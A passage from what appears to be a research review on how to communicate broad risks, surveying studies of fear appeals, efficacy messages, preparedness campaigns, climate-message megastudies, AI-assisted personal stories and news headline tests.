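2. If the threat seems serious, the reader becomes afraid and judges whether they can carry out the recommended action and whether it would work.
3. If they think so, they deal with the danger by taking the action. If not, they deal with the fear, for instance by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever sent the message.

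Suppose a city writes to people near a geological fault: "A strong earthquake could leave your street without water for two weeks." One resident thinks the fault is too far away to matter and throws the letter out. Her neighbour believes the warning and is frightened.

The letter might continue: "Tonight, fill six two-litre bottles from the tap. They will last one person three days, and by then our tankers will have reached you." The neighbour can easily do this and can see why it would help, so she fills the bottles. If the letter instead says that the city needs stronger water mains, she is just as frightened but can do nothing about it. She may decide that the city always exaggerates, or stop opening its letters. According to the model, a more alarming first sentence would make her more likely to fill the bottles in the first case and more likely to dismiss the warning in the second.

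This sequence can apply to broad topics as well as narrow ones. A warning about a danger to all of humanity could easily pass the first step, since the harm is severe and would affect the reader. It is more likely to fail at the second step, if the reader cannot think of anything useful to do.

### The evidence on fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

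The effect varied with the message's content and the action requested. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Type of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a single action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
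| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses personal risk only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses both | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |

Messages with efficacy statements had about twice the effect of those without. Those without still had a positive effect on average, which contradicts the prediction that fear backfires when people don't know what to do. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals made things worse. Some individual studies did find that fear backfired, including a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Jean Watts in which smokers who saw the most frightening message about lung cancer were less likely to go for a chest X-ray.

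In 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (a difference of −0.05, with a wide margin of error). So a campaign that already worries people may gain nothing by making the same message more frightening.

The last three rows of the table concern how close the threat is to the reader. One message about breast cancer said that one woman in fourteen develops the disease, and a more personal version added that the reader ran that risk too. When Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at behaviour alone, messages that stressed both severity and personal risk had a clear effect, while the effect of stressing only severity was uncertain. Stressing severity alone may therefore change people's opinions more reliably than their actions. A warning about a threat to everyone can also make the personal risk explicit, because the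 reader is among those threatened.

In one experiment in the collection, Powell (1965) compared stronger and milder messages about a threat to the listener, the listener's family or the nation. The stronger message shifted attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations when the threat was to the family and by 0.01 when it was to the nation, which fits the usual advice. But when the threat was to the listener, attitudes moved 0.52 standard deviations in the wrong direction. Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, too few to establish any ranking.

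The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is weaker evidence than it looks. Each study randomized who saw the frightening message, but this comparison is between studies, and those that included efficacy statements may also have differed in other ways, such as recommending easier actions. The gap between the two confidence intervals is also small.

### The dispute over whether fear works

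Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a much less favourable conclusion in a 2013 meta-analysis. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured behaviour, which left six studies. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (0.71). *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the argument that followed, in which Kok and colleagues maintain that fear appeals work only in very rare cases and opponents of the method say that it provokes defensive reactions.

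The two sides disagree mainly about which studies should count. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour across a very large literature. Their critics want behavioural evidence from experiments that can test the theory properly, and there is little of it. *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* also counts as few as six such experiments in nearly 70 years of research. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies, by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour. They showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without frightening material, and the fear made no difference to how many got vaccinated. Leventhal and colleagues had found the same with their booklets.

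The sides may also be describing different audiences. A message with no efficacy statement can still reach people who already know what to do, such as students who could walk to a free clinic. Fear might help them a little, as the larger review suggests, but do nothing for a heavy smoker who has failed to quit five times. Both reviews support adding efficacy information to a frightening message. For messages to people who feel unable to act, the critics' stricter evidence seems the better guide, though it comes from only six studies.

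### "Communicating actionable risk"

If instructions matter so much, a campaign might not need much fear. In *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2012) recommend that disaster campaigns focus on what people can do about a danger, with less emphasis on how likely or destructive it is. They call this "communicating actionable risk". They argue that a warning about risk leaves people to work out for themselves that they should act, and that describing the action is more direct.

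The evidence comes from telephone interviews with adults in 3,300 households across the continental United States between April 2007 and February 2008. The researchers interviewed extra people in Washington, New York and Los Angeles, then weighted the answers to represent the country. About 35% of eligible households took part, and the main analysis used the roughly 2,800 with complete answers.

Interviewers asked whether people had taken four precautions: making an emergency plan, storing supplies, buying safety items and copying important documents. On average people had taken 1.2 of them. The interviewers also asked about three kinds of information on preparing for terrorism:

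- content, meaning how many of the four precautions the person had received information about
- density, meaning how many sources and channels had provided information
- observation, meaning how many of the four precautions the person knew someone else had taken.

Wood and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates a chain of relationships together. In their model, information affects what people know, how effective they think the precautions are, and how much they look for more information and discuss it, which sociologists call "milling". These in turn affect preparedness. Each link has a coefficient. A coefficient of 0.33 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the first variable tend to be 0.33 standard deviations higher on the second, if the other variables in the model are equal. To find the strength of an indirect route, one multiplies the coefficients along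 it. Observation, for example, was linked to perceived effectiveness by 0.18, and perceived effectiveness to preparedness by another 0.18, so that route adds about 0.03. Adding up all the routes gives these totals:

| Information | Direct link to preparedness | All routes together |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of other people's precautions | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Content | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Density | None | 0.06 |

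Seeing others prepare was the best predictor of preparedness by a clear margin. Wood and colleagues conclude that people who have already prepared are the best messengers, and that campaigns should encourage them to tell others. The researchers also recommend repeating consistent advice through many channels, although information density had only a small total effect across all routes in the model. The full model accounted for 38% of the variation in preparedness.

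The study cannot show that information about actions works better than information about risk, because its questions about information covered only precautions, not the likelihood or consequences of an attack. Wood and colleagues left the role of risk perception to future research. They cite earlier work in which preparedness for earthquakes was more closely related to the perceived effectiveness of precautions than to perceived risk. But someone who has bolted a bookcase to the wall may then feel safer, which would hide any effect that fear had on the decision to do it.

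The survey was also cross-sectional, meaning it questioned each person only once. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows from theory, and a good statistical fit does not confirm that direction. A person who has just stored water may notice advice about storing water, ask friends what they have stored and remember the answers. Cautious people may have cautious friends. A family in Los Angeles may prepare for earthquakes, live among others who do the same, and hear a lot of official advice. This last possibility is quite likely to matter, because the survey counted precautions taken for any reason, while the questions about advice concerned terrorism. An experiment that gave some households the advice at random would avoid most of these problems.

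### Alerts without instructions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States government tried something close to a pure risk message. In 2002 President George W. Bush set up the Homeland Security Advisory System, which rated the threat of terrorism on five coloured levels, from green (low) to red (severe). The national level never went below yellow, the middle of the scale. *Improbable Success* (Cox, 2010), a thesis by an emergency manager in Arizona, describes the public as confused by the system and local governments as burdened by its costs. In 2004 a congressional watchdog recommended that warnings state the nature, time and place of a threat and tell people how to protect themselves.

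Cox doubted this was possible. Terrorists can read a detailed warning and change their plans, whereas a hurricane warning has no effect on the hurricane. Intelligence agencies may also need the same details to stop the attack. He proposed abandoning the colours and educating the public in general resilience.

In 2011 the government replaced the colours with two alert levels. According to *Underestimating terrorism threat* (de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2025), an "elevated" alert means there is credible information about a threat but only general information about its time and target. An "imminent" alert requires a credible, specific threat in the near future. The government had issued no alerts by 2015, when it added bulletins about general trends in terrorism. A rule that favours specific warnings can leave an agency unable to mention a real but diffuse danger. Organisations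 that work on broad challenges would face the same problem if they spoke only about identified threats.

De Vries and colleagues argue that vague alerts can make people underestimate a threat. A reader who cannot tell what "substantial" means is less motivated to think about the warning, relies on mental shortcuts and falls back on the common belief that bad things happen to other people. British officials lowered the threat level in May 2005, two months before the London bombings, and many people wrongly took this to mean they could be less alert. De Vries and colleagues recommend simple wording, a clear call to action and the same system in every country. Their paper reviews existing research and contains no experiment, so the full sequence from vague wording to complacency remains a hypothesis. They also know of no peer-reviewed test of the best-known call to action on terrorism, the American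 slogan "If You See Something, Say Something".

### Advice for an armed attack

Some governments avoid giving such advice because they expect it to frighten people. Denmark was one of them when British police began telling the public to "Run, Hide, Tell" in an armed attack. Pearce, Lindekilde and colleagues tested the British material on 3,003 people in the two countries in the summer of 2016 (*Communicating with the public about marauding terrorist firearms attacks*, 2019). They randomly assigned people to a film, a leaflet or no information, then asked them to imagine an attack on a shopping centre while a companion was inside a shop.

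The advice did not make people in either country feel more at risk. In Britain, the film slightly lowered people's sense of personal risk, from 2.56 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. Both formats raised trust in police advice. The table shows what people said they would do, leaving out those who were unsure.

| Stage and intention | No information | Leaflet | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run: escape by a safe route, without waiting or searching for the companion | 19.3% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
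| Hide: silence the phone and make no calls | 10.7% | 11.2% | 21.9% |
| Tell: after escaping, call or text the companion, who may still be hiding | 74.2% | 55.0% | 40.6% |

The first two rows show safe behaviour, and the third shows a mistake that could give away the companion's hiding place. The film roughly doubled the safe responses and almost halved the dangerous one. The leaflet had less effect, and almost none at the hiding stage. Pearce and colleagues think this is because the film explained the reasons for the advice, while much of the leaflet was reassurance.

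Even after the film, most people did not give a fully safe response at the first two stages. Confidence in the advice was high, but many people thought that following it would stop them from helping someone they cared about. This concern predicted unsafe intentions at every stage and weakened the benefit of believing that the advice works. A campaign that tells people what to do may therefore also need to address what they think they would give up by doing it.

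The experiment measured only what people intended to do in an imaginary attack. It also had no group that learned about the threat without receiving advice, so it shows the value of providing threat information and advice together, compared with providing neither, but not how much the advice contributed.

Household advice has since become common in Europe. Sweden sent a booklet on crisis and war to every household in late 2024, and in March 2025 the European Commission said people should keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours. These campaigns recommend specific actions for many dangers, from storms to invasion, because the same water and batteries help in most of them. Sending the same booklet to everyone at once makes its effect hard to measure, since no comparable households go without it. A government could learn much more by sending it to randomly chosen districts a few months early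 and comparing what people there had stored with what people in other districts had.

### When the only action is political

Nearly all the actions in this research protect the person who takes them. Of the 248 samples in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 202 concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, but the true effect could plausibly be close to zero.

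A resident who fills six bottles will have water after an earthquake even if nobody else on the street prepares. No household can take a comparable precaution against a global catastrophe. The useful actions are mostly political, such as writing to a legislator, and they succeed only if many other people take part. Readers may feel able to write a letter (self-efficacy) but can reasonably doubt that one more letter will change anything (response efficacy). When they do doubt it, the extended parallel process model predicts that a frightening message will lead them to deny the danger or avoid the subject.

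A letter can still be worthwhile to someone who cares about other people. If it has one chance in ten million of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people, it saves 800 lives on average, far more than any water bottle would. But this argument depends on people giving full weight to a very large number and a very small probability, and experiments on scope neglect and on insurance against unlikely losses suggest that many people give full weight to neither.

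Evidence from elections is more encouraging, because millions of people vote even though one vote almost never decides the result. David Nickerson and Todd Rogers (2010) tested a plan much like the tetanus one before the 2008 Democratic primary in Pennsylvania. Callers asked some voters what time they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout among the people they reached rose by about four percentage points, so a plan can apparently help people carry out a political act as well as a medical one. However, most of these people probably already saw voting as a duty, and few feel the same about writing to a legislator about AI.

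Findings about how other people influence household preparedness are harder to apply to political action. In a Michigan experiment by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer (2008), a letter that promised to tell neighbours who had voted raised turnout from about 30% to 38%. This resembles the strong link between observing others and preparing in the American household survey, though the letter added social pressure. But Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) found the opposite effect in Hong Kong, where students became less likely to join a protest when they learned that more fellow students planned to go than they had expected. Some may have felt they were no longer needed, whereas people have no similar reason to store less water when their neighbours have stored some.

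A campaigner could make a political request feel more effective by attaching it to a nearer goal, without narrowing the warning itself. A reader asked to "help prevent human extinction" can't judge what one letter adds. The reader would have a reason to think a call could matter if the campaign said, "The committee votes on Tuesday, two members are undecided, and their offices count the calls they receive." The facts would have to be true, and a campaign can't say this every week. The vaccination and preparedness studies did not test such a request. Experiments with doom messages about the climate, and with fear and hope in messages about AI, come closer.

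## Experiments on making a distant global risk feel close

Climate change has many causes and affects almost everyone, and no household can prevent it alone. This makes it much like the broad challenges that foresight and AI-risk organisations work on. Researchers have tested far more messages about climate change than about any other broad challenge. Several recent experiments each compared more than ten messages on the same outcomes, with thousands of participants.

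The results may not fully apply to newer risks. A message that fails on climate change could still work on a risk that people know less about. People have heard about climate change for decades, and in the United States their views tend to follow party lines, so one more message may not change them much. People can also see some of the effects of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves, but nobody has lived through the loss of control over an AI system.

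### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran the widest test so far. They asked behavioural scientists to propose messages and exercises, and chose eleven of the 36 proposals. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the eleven or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

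These three are the most relevant to distance and fear:

- The reduced-distance exercise described two recent disasters in the participant's own part of the world. Americans, for example, read about a record heatwave and two hurricanes. Participants then wrote about how climate change would affect them, their family and their community.
- The doom message described the consequences of climate change in alarming language, with pictures. It told readers who worried about polar bears and melting glaciers that they were "barely scratching the surface".
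- The letter exercise asked participants to write to a young child, who would read the letter as an adult in about 2055. They described what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave the child a habitable planet.

Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief with four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency", and policy support with nine proposals, from carbon taxes to forest protection. They also asked whether people would use social media to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. The last outcome was a task in which participants could search pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

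| Outcome | Overall average | Most effective intervention | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (0 to 100) | 85.7 | Reduced distance | +2.3% |
| Policy support (0 to 100) | 72.2 | Letter | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | 56.9% | Doom | +12.1% |
| Trees planted (0 to 8) | 5.2 | None | No increase |

The doom message led to the most sharing, and the reduced-distance exercise led to the strongest belief. But people who received either one, or who wrote the letter, planted fewer trees than the control group. The best choice for an organisation therefore depends on which outcome it wants to improve.

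The doom message also reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, although it made even sceptics more willing to share the tip. The drop in support fits the theory that people who are frightened and feel unable to help may dismiss the danger. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the tree-planting result, in which planting a few trees may seem futile when the problem looks insurmountable.

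Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the tree task came last. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions appeared to increase planting. This adjustment doesn't settle the question, because people who take longer over an exercise may differ in other ways. In a commentary on the website Resilience, members of the team warn of "very serious downsides to doomerism". The result for sceptics' policy views supports that warning better than the tree-planting result does.

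The letter's success complicates the advice to make a risk feel close, which a campaigner could take to mean "soon". The letter set the consequences about thirty years in the future and connected them to a child, so it may have reduced social distance without reducing distance in time.

All the effects on belief and policy support were small. Belief was already high, so it had little room to rise, and the reduced-distance exercise worked best on people who were unsure. The exercise combined nearby disasters, concrete detail and a personal writing task, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

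### Local and near-term messages

Smaller experiments on closeness itself have had mixed results. Charlotte Jones, Donald Hine and Anthony Marks (2017) found that presenting climate change as closer increased people's concern and their intentions to act, such as by saving energy. The reduced-distance exercise drew on their work. But when Alexa Spence and Nick Pidgeon (2010) gave British students information about either local or distant effects, those who read about distant ones judged climate change to be more severe. This may be because residents of a mild, wealthy country find the local effects less frightening than the global ones.

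Sometimes the message does not even make the risk feel closer. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* tested messages that presented climate change as closer in time and socially, and found inconsistent effects on how distant it felt to people.

Closeness may also change how people reach a judgment without changing the average judgment. In two experiments for *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, Adrian Brügger and colleagues found that people relied more on their scepticism to judge the risk and decide what to support when they considered climate change from a distance, and more on fear when they considered it from close up. A local message might then win over a sceptic who is easily frightened and lose a believer who isn't, which could leave the average unchanged. The researchers based their prediction on construal level theory, whose central effect has since proved tiny, so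 their explanation is less certain than the result.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, question the whole strategy. They reviewed the research and found that:

- in opinion polls, most people already say that climate change is happening now and nearby
- people who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it
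- reducing the distance does not reliably make people do more.

If they are right, a local message mostly repeats what people already think. But in some countries a large minority still sees climate change as distant. According to figures cited in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), about 40% of Americans see little or no impact of climate change in their communities and do not expect much in the next thirty years. The argument from polls also applies only to climate change. Another global risk might feel much more distant, which would leave more distance for a message to remove.

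The experiment by Sinclair and colleagues gives more direct evidence that distance is not the main obstacle. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or to a control group, then asked whether they intended to take actions such as driving less, donating or volunteering. The most effective intervention asked people to imagine and write about themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child came a close second.

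The researchers tested four versions of the imagination exercise, varying who was in the story (the participant or a fictional character) and whether the future was bad or good. Imagining a bad future for a fictional character also strengthened intentions, but less than imagining one for oneself. Neither version with a good future had a clear effect. Comparing the participant and character versions isolates personal involvement better than most comparisons do, because the task was otherwise much the same.

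None of the exercises that relied mainly on thinking about the future made climate change feel closer in time, place or social connection. The most effective one increased fear, anger and perceived risk, and Sinclair and colleagues conclude that reducing distance may not be necessary. However, their questions on distance may have missed a change in how close it felt, because someone who has just imagined their own home flooding may still give the same answer about when and where climate change happens. The study also measured only intentions.

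### New justifications and calls to act together

A campaigner could also give people a different reason to support action, instead of trying to make the danger feel closer. Jobs, health and community life are closer to most people's daily concerns than the global temperature. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by its effect on climate risk, the economy, communities or health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to change their own behaviour and to act as citizens.

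The justification made almost no difference to any of the three, and sceptics responded no better than other people. The experiments reused some wording from a 2012 study by Paul Bain and colleagues, in which similar arguments persuaded people who denied climate change. Bernauer and McGrath think participants had already heard so many competing arguments, and held such settled political views, that another short text could not change much. They advise policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because a new one would use money and public attention for an uncertain gain.

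With 1,664 people divided among several texts, the experiments could easily have missed an effect of a few points. A larger study suggests that such effects exist. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the study plan before there were results, so publication did not depend on the outcome. Six messages changed more than one attitude, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes.

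Messages also change people's knowledge more easily than their support for action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told some of its 10,527 participants how widely scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected their estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a medium effect. Belief in climate change rose by at most 0.10 standard deviations and worry by about 0.05, and support for public action did not rise directly. Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no difference.

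Results were better when the message gave people reason to think acting together works. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured advocacy, such as signing petitions, donating and writing to a representative. The most consistently effective intervention described campaigns that had succeeded, including the Sunrise Movement's part in passing a major climate law. It also told participants that taking action makes people happier and more connected to others, and asked them to write about such experiences. Compared with the control group, it increased efforts to raise public awareness by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6.

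The message gave examples of a response that had worked, rather than narrowing the subject to one local threat. Follow-up analyses suggested that it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that collective action is effective. This is some of the best evidence on a danger for which the most useful actions are political.

Figures about the effects of individual actions seem less useful. In the study by Sinclair and colleagues, participants received information about how much various actions reduce emissions, including feedback on their own carbon footprints. This convinced them that the actions mattered but did not make them intend more strongly to take them. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they don't directly show that stories of success work better than figures.

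Goldwert and colleagues also tested a message about the costs of climate change to the reader's own household. It raised promises to fly less and eat less beef by 6 points, the largest increase of any message, although the message about successful campaigns did about as well. Presenting a risk as personal may therefore lead people towards individual action, which is a drawback for an organisation that wants new laws. The household message also mentioned collective action and asked people how they might get involved, so its effects can't be attributed to closeness alone.

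One outcome was whether participants wrote a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. In the control group, 41% wrote one. The intervention that most increased letter writing presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would raise 41% to about 47%. These participants had already agreed to spend time on a survey, so few campaigns could expect a rate near 41% from their audience. The researchers contacted participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any of the effects lasted.

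### Writing oneself into the risk

Most of these messages were the same for everyone in a country. Ashkinaze and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested a way to make a policy risk personal for each reader. Their As-If Machine is a web application in which a person and an AI model together write a story about that person's life after some event.

The participant answers questions about their circumstances. The AI uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect the participant, and outline a plot. The participant then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the AI suggests a few words that they can accept or ignore. In practice, the AI mostly supplied physical detail and plot, and people supplied thoughts and feelings.

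The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. In the story, the participant needed a specialist but had to wait 14 months for an appointment because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday services such as card payments and navigation. Participants wrote for about six or seven minutes.

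Each experiment had two control groups. One read a story by experts on the same issue. The science funding story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and the satellite story was a scenario from a NATO workshop. Comparison with this group shows whether the As-If Machine does better than an ordinary persuasive story. The other group used the same software to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. Comparison with this group shows how much of the effect comes from the issue, since any effect of writing a personal story with an AI would appear in both groups.

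The table gives the advantage of the As-If Machine over each control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 | 0.67 |

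The effects on closeness were almost the same for the two issues, but the effects on attitudes differed. People who had spent six minutes imagining the consequences of a cut to science funding were only slightly more supportive of that funding than people who had written about an unrelated topic, a celebrity. The difference was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.24, so it could easily be due to chance.

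Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the expert stories' own effect. Compared with unrelated writing, they increased closeness by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, and changed attitudes by about −0.06 for science funding and 0.13 for satellites. An ordinary story can apparently make an issue feel much closer while barely changing what people want done about it. The As-If Machine's effect on attitudes to science funding looked slightly larger against the expert story than against unrelated writing because the expert story seems to have had no effect on those attitudes, and the two control groups differed by no more than chance would produce.

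The As-If Machine had more effect on people who knew little about an issue. In the first experiment, 488 participants rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale. Among them, the As-If Machine improved attitudes by 0.32 compared with the expert story and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among everyone else, its effects on attitudes were close to zero. The satellite estimates followed the same pattern, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar participants was clear only in comparisons with unrelated writing.

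Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had already made up their minds about science funding. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and political ideology better predicted people's views on it. The same increase in closeness also went with a larger difference in attitudes to satellite cybersecurity than to science funding. Bernauer and McGrath gave a similar explanation for the weak effects of new justifications for climate policy.

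The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how settled people's views were. The attitude questions also differed between the experiments. The first had only two, about the benefits of science and its share of federal spending, while the second had seven, about the importance of satellite security, spending on it and opposition to cuts. The researchers changed the questions partly because they could not tell whether the first two had missed an effect.

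Making a risk feel close is therefore easier than changing views on policy, though how much easier depends on the issue. A personal story about a little-known risk may also win support for a policy, while one about a familiar and politically divided issue may only make people feel more involved. If this applies to AI, personal stories should change policy views less as coverage grows and opinions settle.

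The experiments measured everything immediately after the task, so they cannot show how long the effects last. They also did not record real political action or separate the effect of personal detail from that of writing the story oneself. Both risks were smaller than a global catastrophe. People may find it easier to accept an imagined day without card payments than the end of civilisation, and one participant found even the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

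Participants' comments also suggest that a precise detail can help one reader picture the danger and give another a reason to reject it. The 14-month wait was among the details they most often praised and most often criticised. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, which accounted for about 13% of the criticisms of the science-funding story. About 17% of the criticisms of the satellite story said that it did not explain how the attack caused the disruption or how better security could have prevented it. A personal story meant to win support for a law on a global risk probably needs to explain how the threat causes harm and how the law could prevent it.

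## What people click, read and share

Participants in the climate experiments had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. In ordinary life, a warning competes with everything else on the screen, and most people who see its headline don't click on it. The popular claim about engagement is mainly about whether people click. News publishers have run many thousands of tests of what gets people to click, but nearly all of them compared headlines rather than topics.

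### How a headline test works

A publisher writes several headlines for one story. When someone opens the website, software shows them one of the headlines at random and records whether they click. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the headline appeared. The story, the author and the date are the same for every version, so each test is a randomised experiment on the headline.

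The largest public collection of these tests comes from Upworthy, an American website that started in 2012 and became famous for headlines designed to spread on social media. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests that the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Visitors saw the test headlines about 538 million times and clicked on them about 8.2 million times.

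*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) lists four headlines for one story, which was about a girl's reaction to cartoon drawings of children. The most successful headline, which ended "But It Still Crushed Me", had a click-through rate of 1.10%. The least successful, which referred to "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In", had a rate of 0.66%. The headline about the world did worse, as the popular claim would predict, but the most successful one was not very specific and didn't mention the cartoons.

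The difference could also be luck. Each Upworthy headline appeared only about 3,600 times on average, so the two rates would mean about 39 clicks and 24. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and more often when comparing the best and worst of four headlines. Researchers therefore pool thousands of tests to see whether headlines with a certain feature tend to get more clicks.

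The archive has one known fault, which Matias and colleagues reported in a later correction. They found that 7,004 of the tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, may not have been properly randomized. They then worked with the researchers behind six studies that had used the data, and the Upworthy Research Archive reports that none of the earlier findings changed materially.

### Negative and frightening words

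Robertson and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of the tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline.

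Whole headlines differ by much more than that. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) shows two headlines for the same story with rates of 12.3% and 5.5%. The more successful headline contained a negative word and the other a positive one, but they also differed in other ways.

Among negative words, those associated with sadness brought more clicks, while those associated with fear brought fewer, by about 0.7% for each standard deviation. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear would increase clicks. They point out that much of the earlier research measured sharing, which is public, whereas people click in private, and that the two may depend on different emotions. The climate experiment in 63 countries loosely fits this idea, since its doom message increased people's willingness to share a tip more than any other message did.

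A group that warns of extinction therefore can't assume that an alarming headline will attract more readers. But the loss of clicks is so small that the group could reasonably ignore it if the alarming version works better on the people who read it.

How people respond to negative headlines also depends on why they are reading. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* describes controlled experiments in which people who wanted credible information suspected that negative headlines were manipulative and engaged less, even when the topic was important. People reading for enjoyment sometimes found the same language appealing. A research institute presumably has more readers who want credible information than Upworthy did.

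### Concrete and simple headlines

Upworthy was known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hint at a story but leave out the main fact. Earlier experiments conflicted on whether these headlines beat informative ones. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) suspected that this depends on how much the headlines already reveal.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias gave every headline a concreteness score, the average of ratings people had given its individual words. On this scale "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" scores 1.62, and they gave names of people, places and organisations a 5. The headline scores correlated fairly well (0.61) with people's ratings of whole headlines. They then compared headlines within 8,977 tests.

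| Average concreteness of the headlines in a test | Share of tests | Effect of being more concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No clear difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

In Upworthy's tests, more concrete headlines lost far more often than they won, though the effects were modest. Among the vaguest headlines, the researchers' model predicts 91 clicks per 10,000 views for a more concrete version and 86 for a less concrete one. Among the most concrete, it predicts 106 for the more concrete version and 117 for the less concrete one. People may skip a very vague headline because it gives them no reason to care, and a very detailed one because it leaves them nothing to find out. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias caution that Upworthy's visitors may have liked vagueness more than most people do, in which case other audiences would prefer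 somewhat more detail.

This result is compatible with the evidence that concrete details make a risk seem more likely, because the headline tests measured whether people open a story, while the psychological experiments measured what people think after reading a description. A writer can leave details out of the headline and put them in the article.

Simple wording has a more consistent advantage, though a tiny one. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, combined four features, including common words and readability, into a simplicity score. Simpler headlines tended to get more clicks across 7,371 tests at the *Washington Post* and 22,664 at Upworthy. The correlations were 0.055 and 0.022, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3% of the variation at the *Post* and 0.05% at Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues estimate that a difference of a tenth of a percentage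 point would bring more than 200,000 readers to a newspaper with 70 million visitors a month. The same difference would bring about 20 readers to an institute with 20,000 newsletter subscribers.

A warning's simplicity is also separate from its scope. "AI could kill everyone" is about as broad as a warning can be, but it is much simpler than the narrower warning "Adversarial inputs may compromise hospital triage software".

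Shulman and colleagues also asked professional writers, many of them journalists, to pick the winner in six pairs of *Washington Post* headlines, and the writers did no better than chance. This is a reason to be wary of confident professional advice about what attracts readers, including the advice to be specific.

### Comparing one topic with another

All these tests compare headlines for the same story. They can help an organisation word a headline about extinction from AI, but they can't show whether a story about chatbots and children would have attracted more people.

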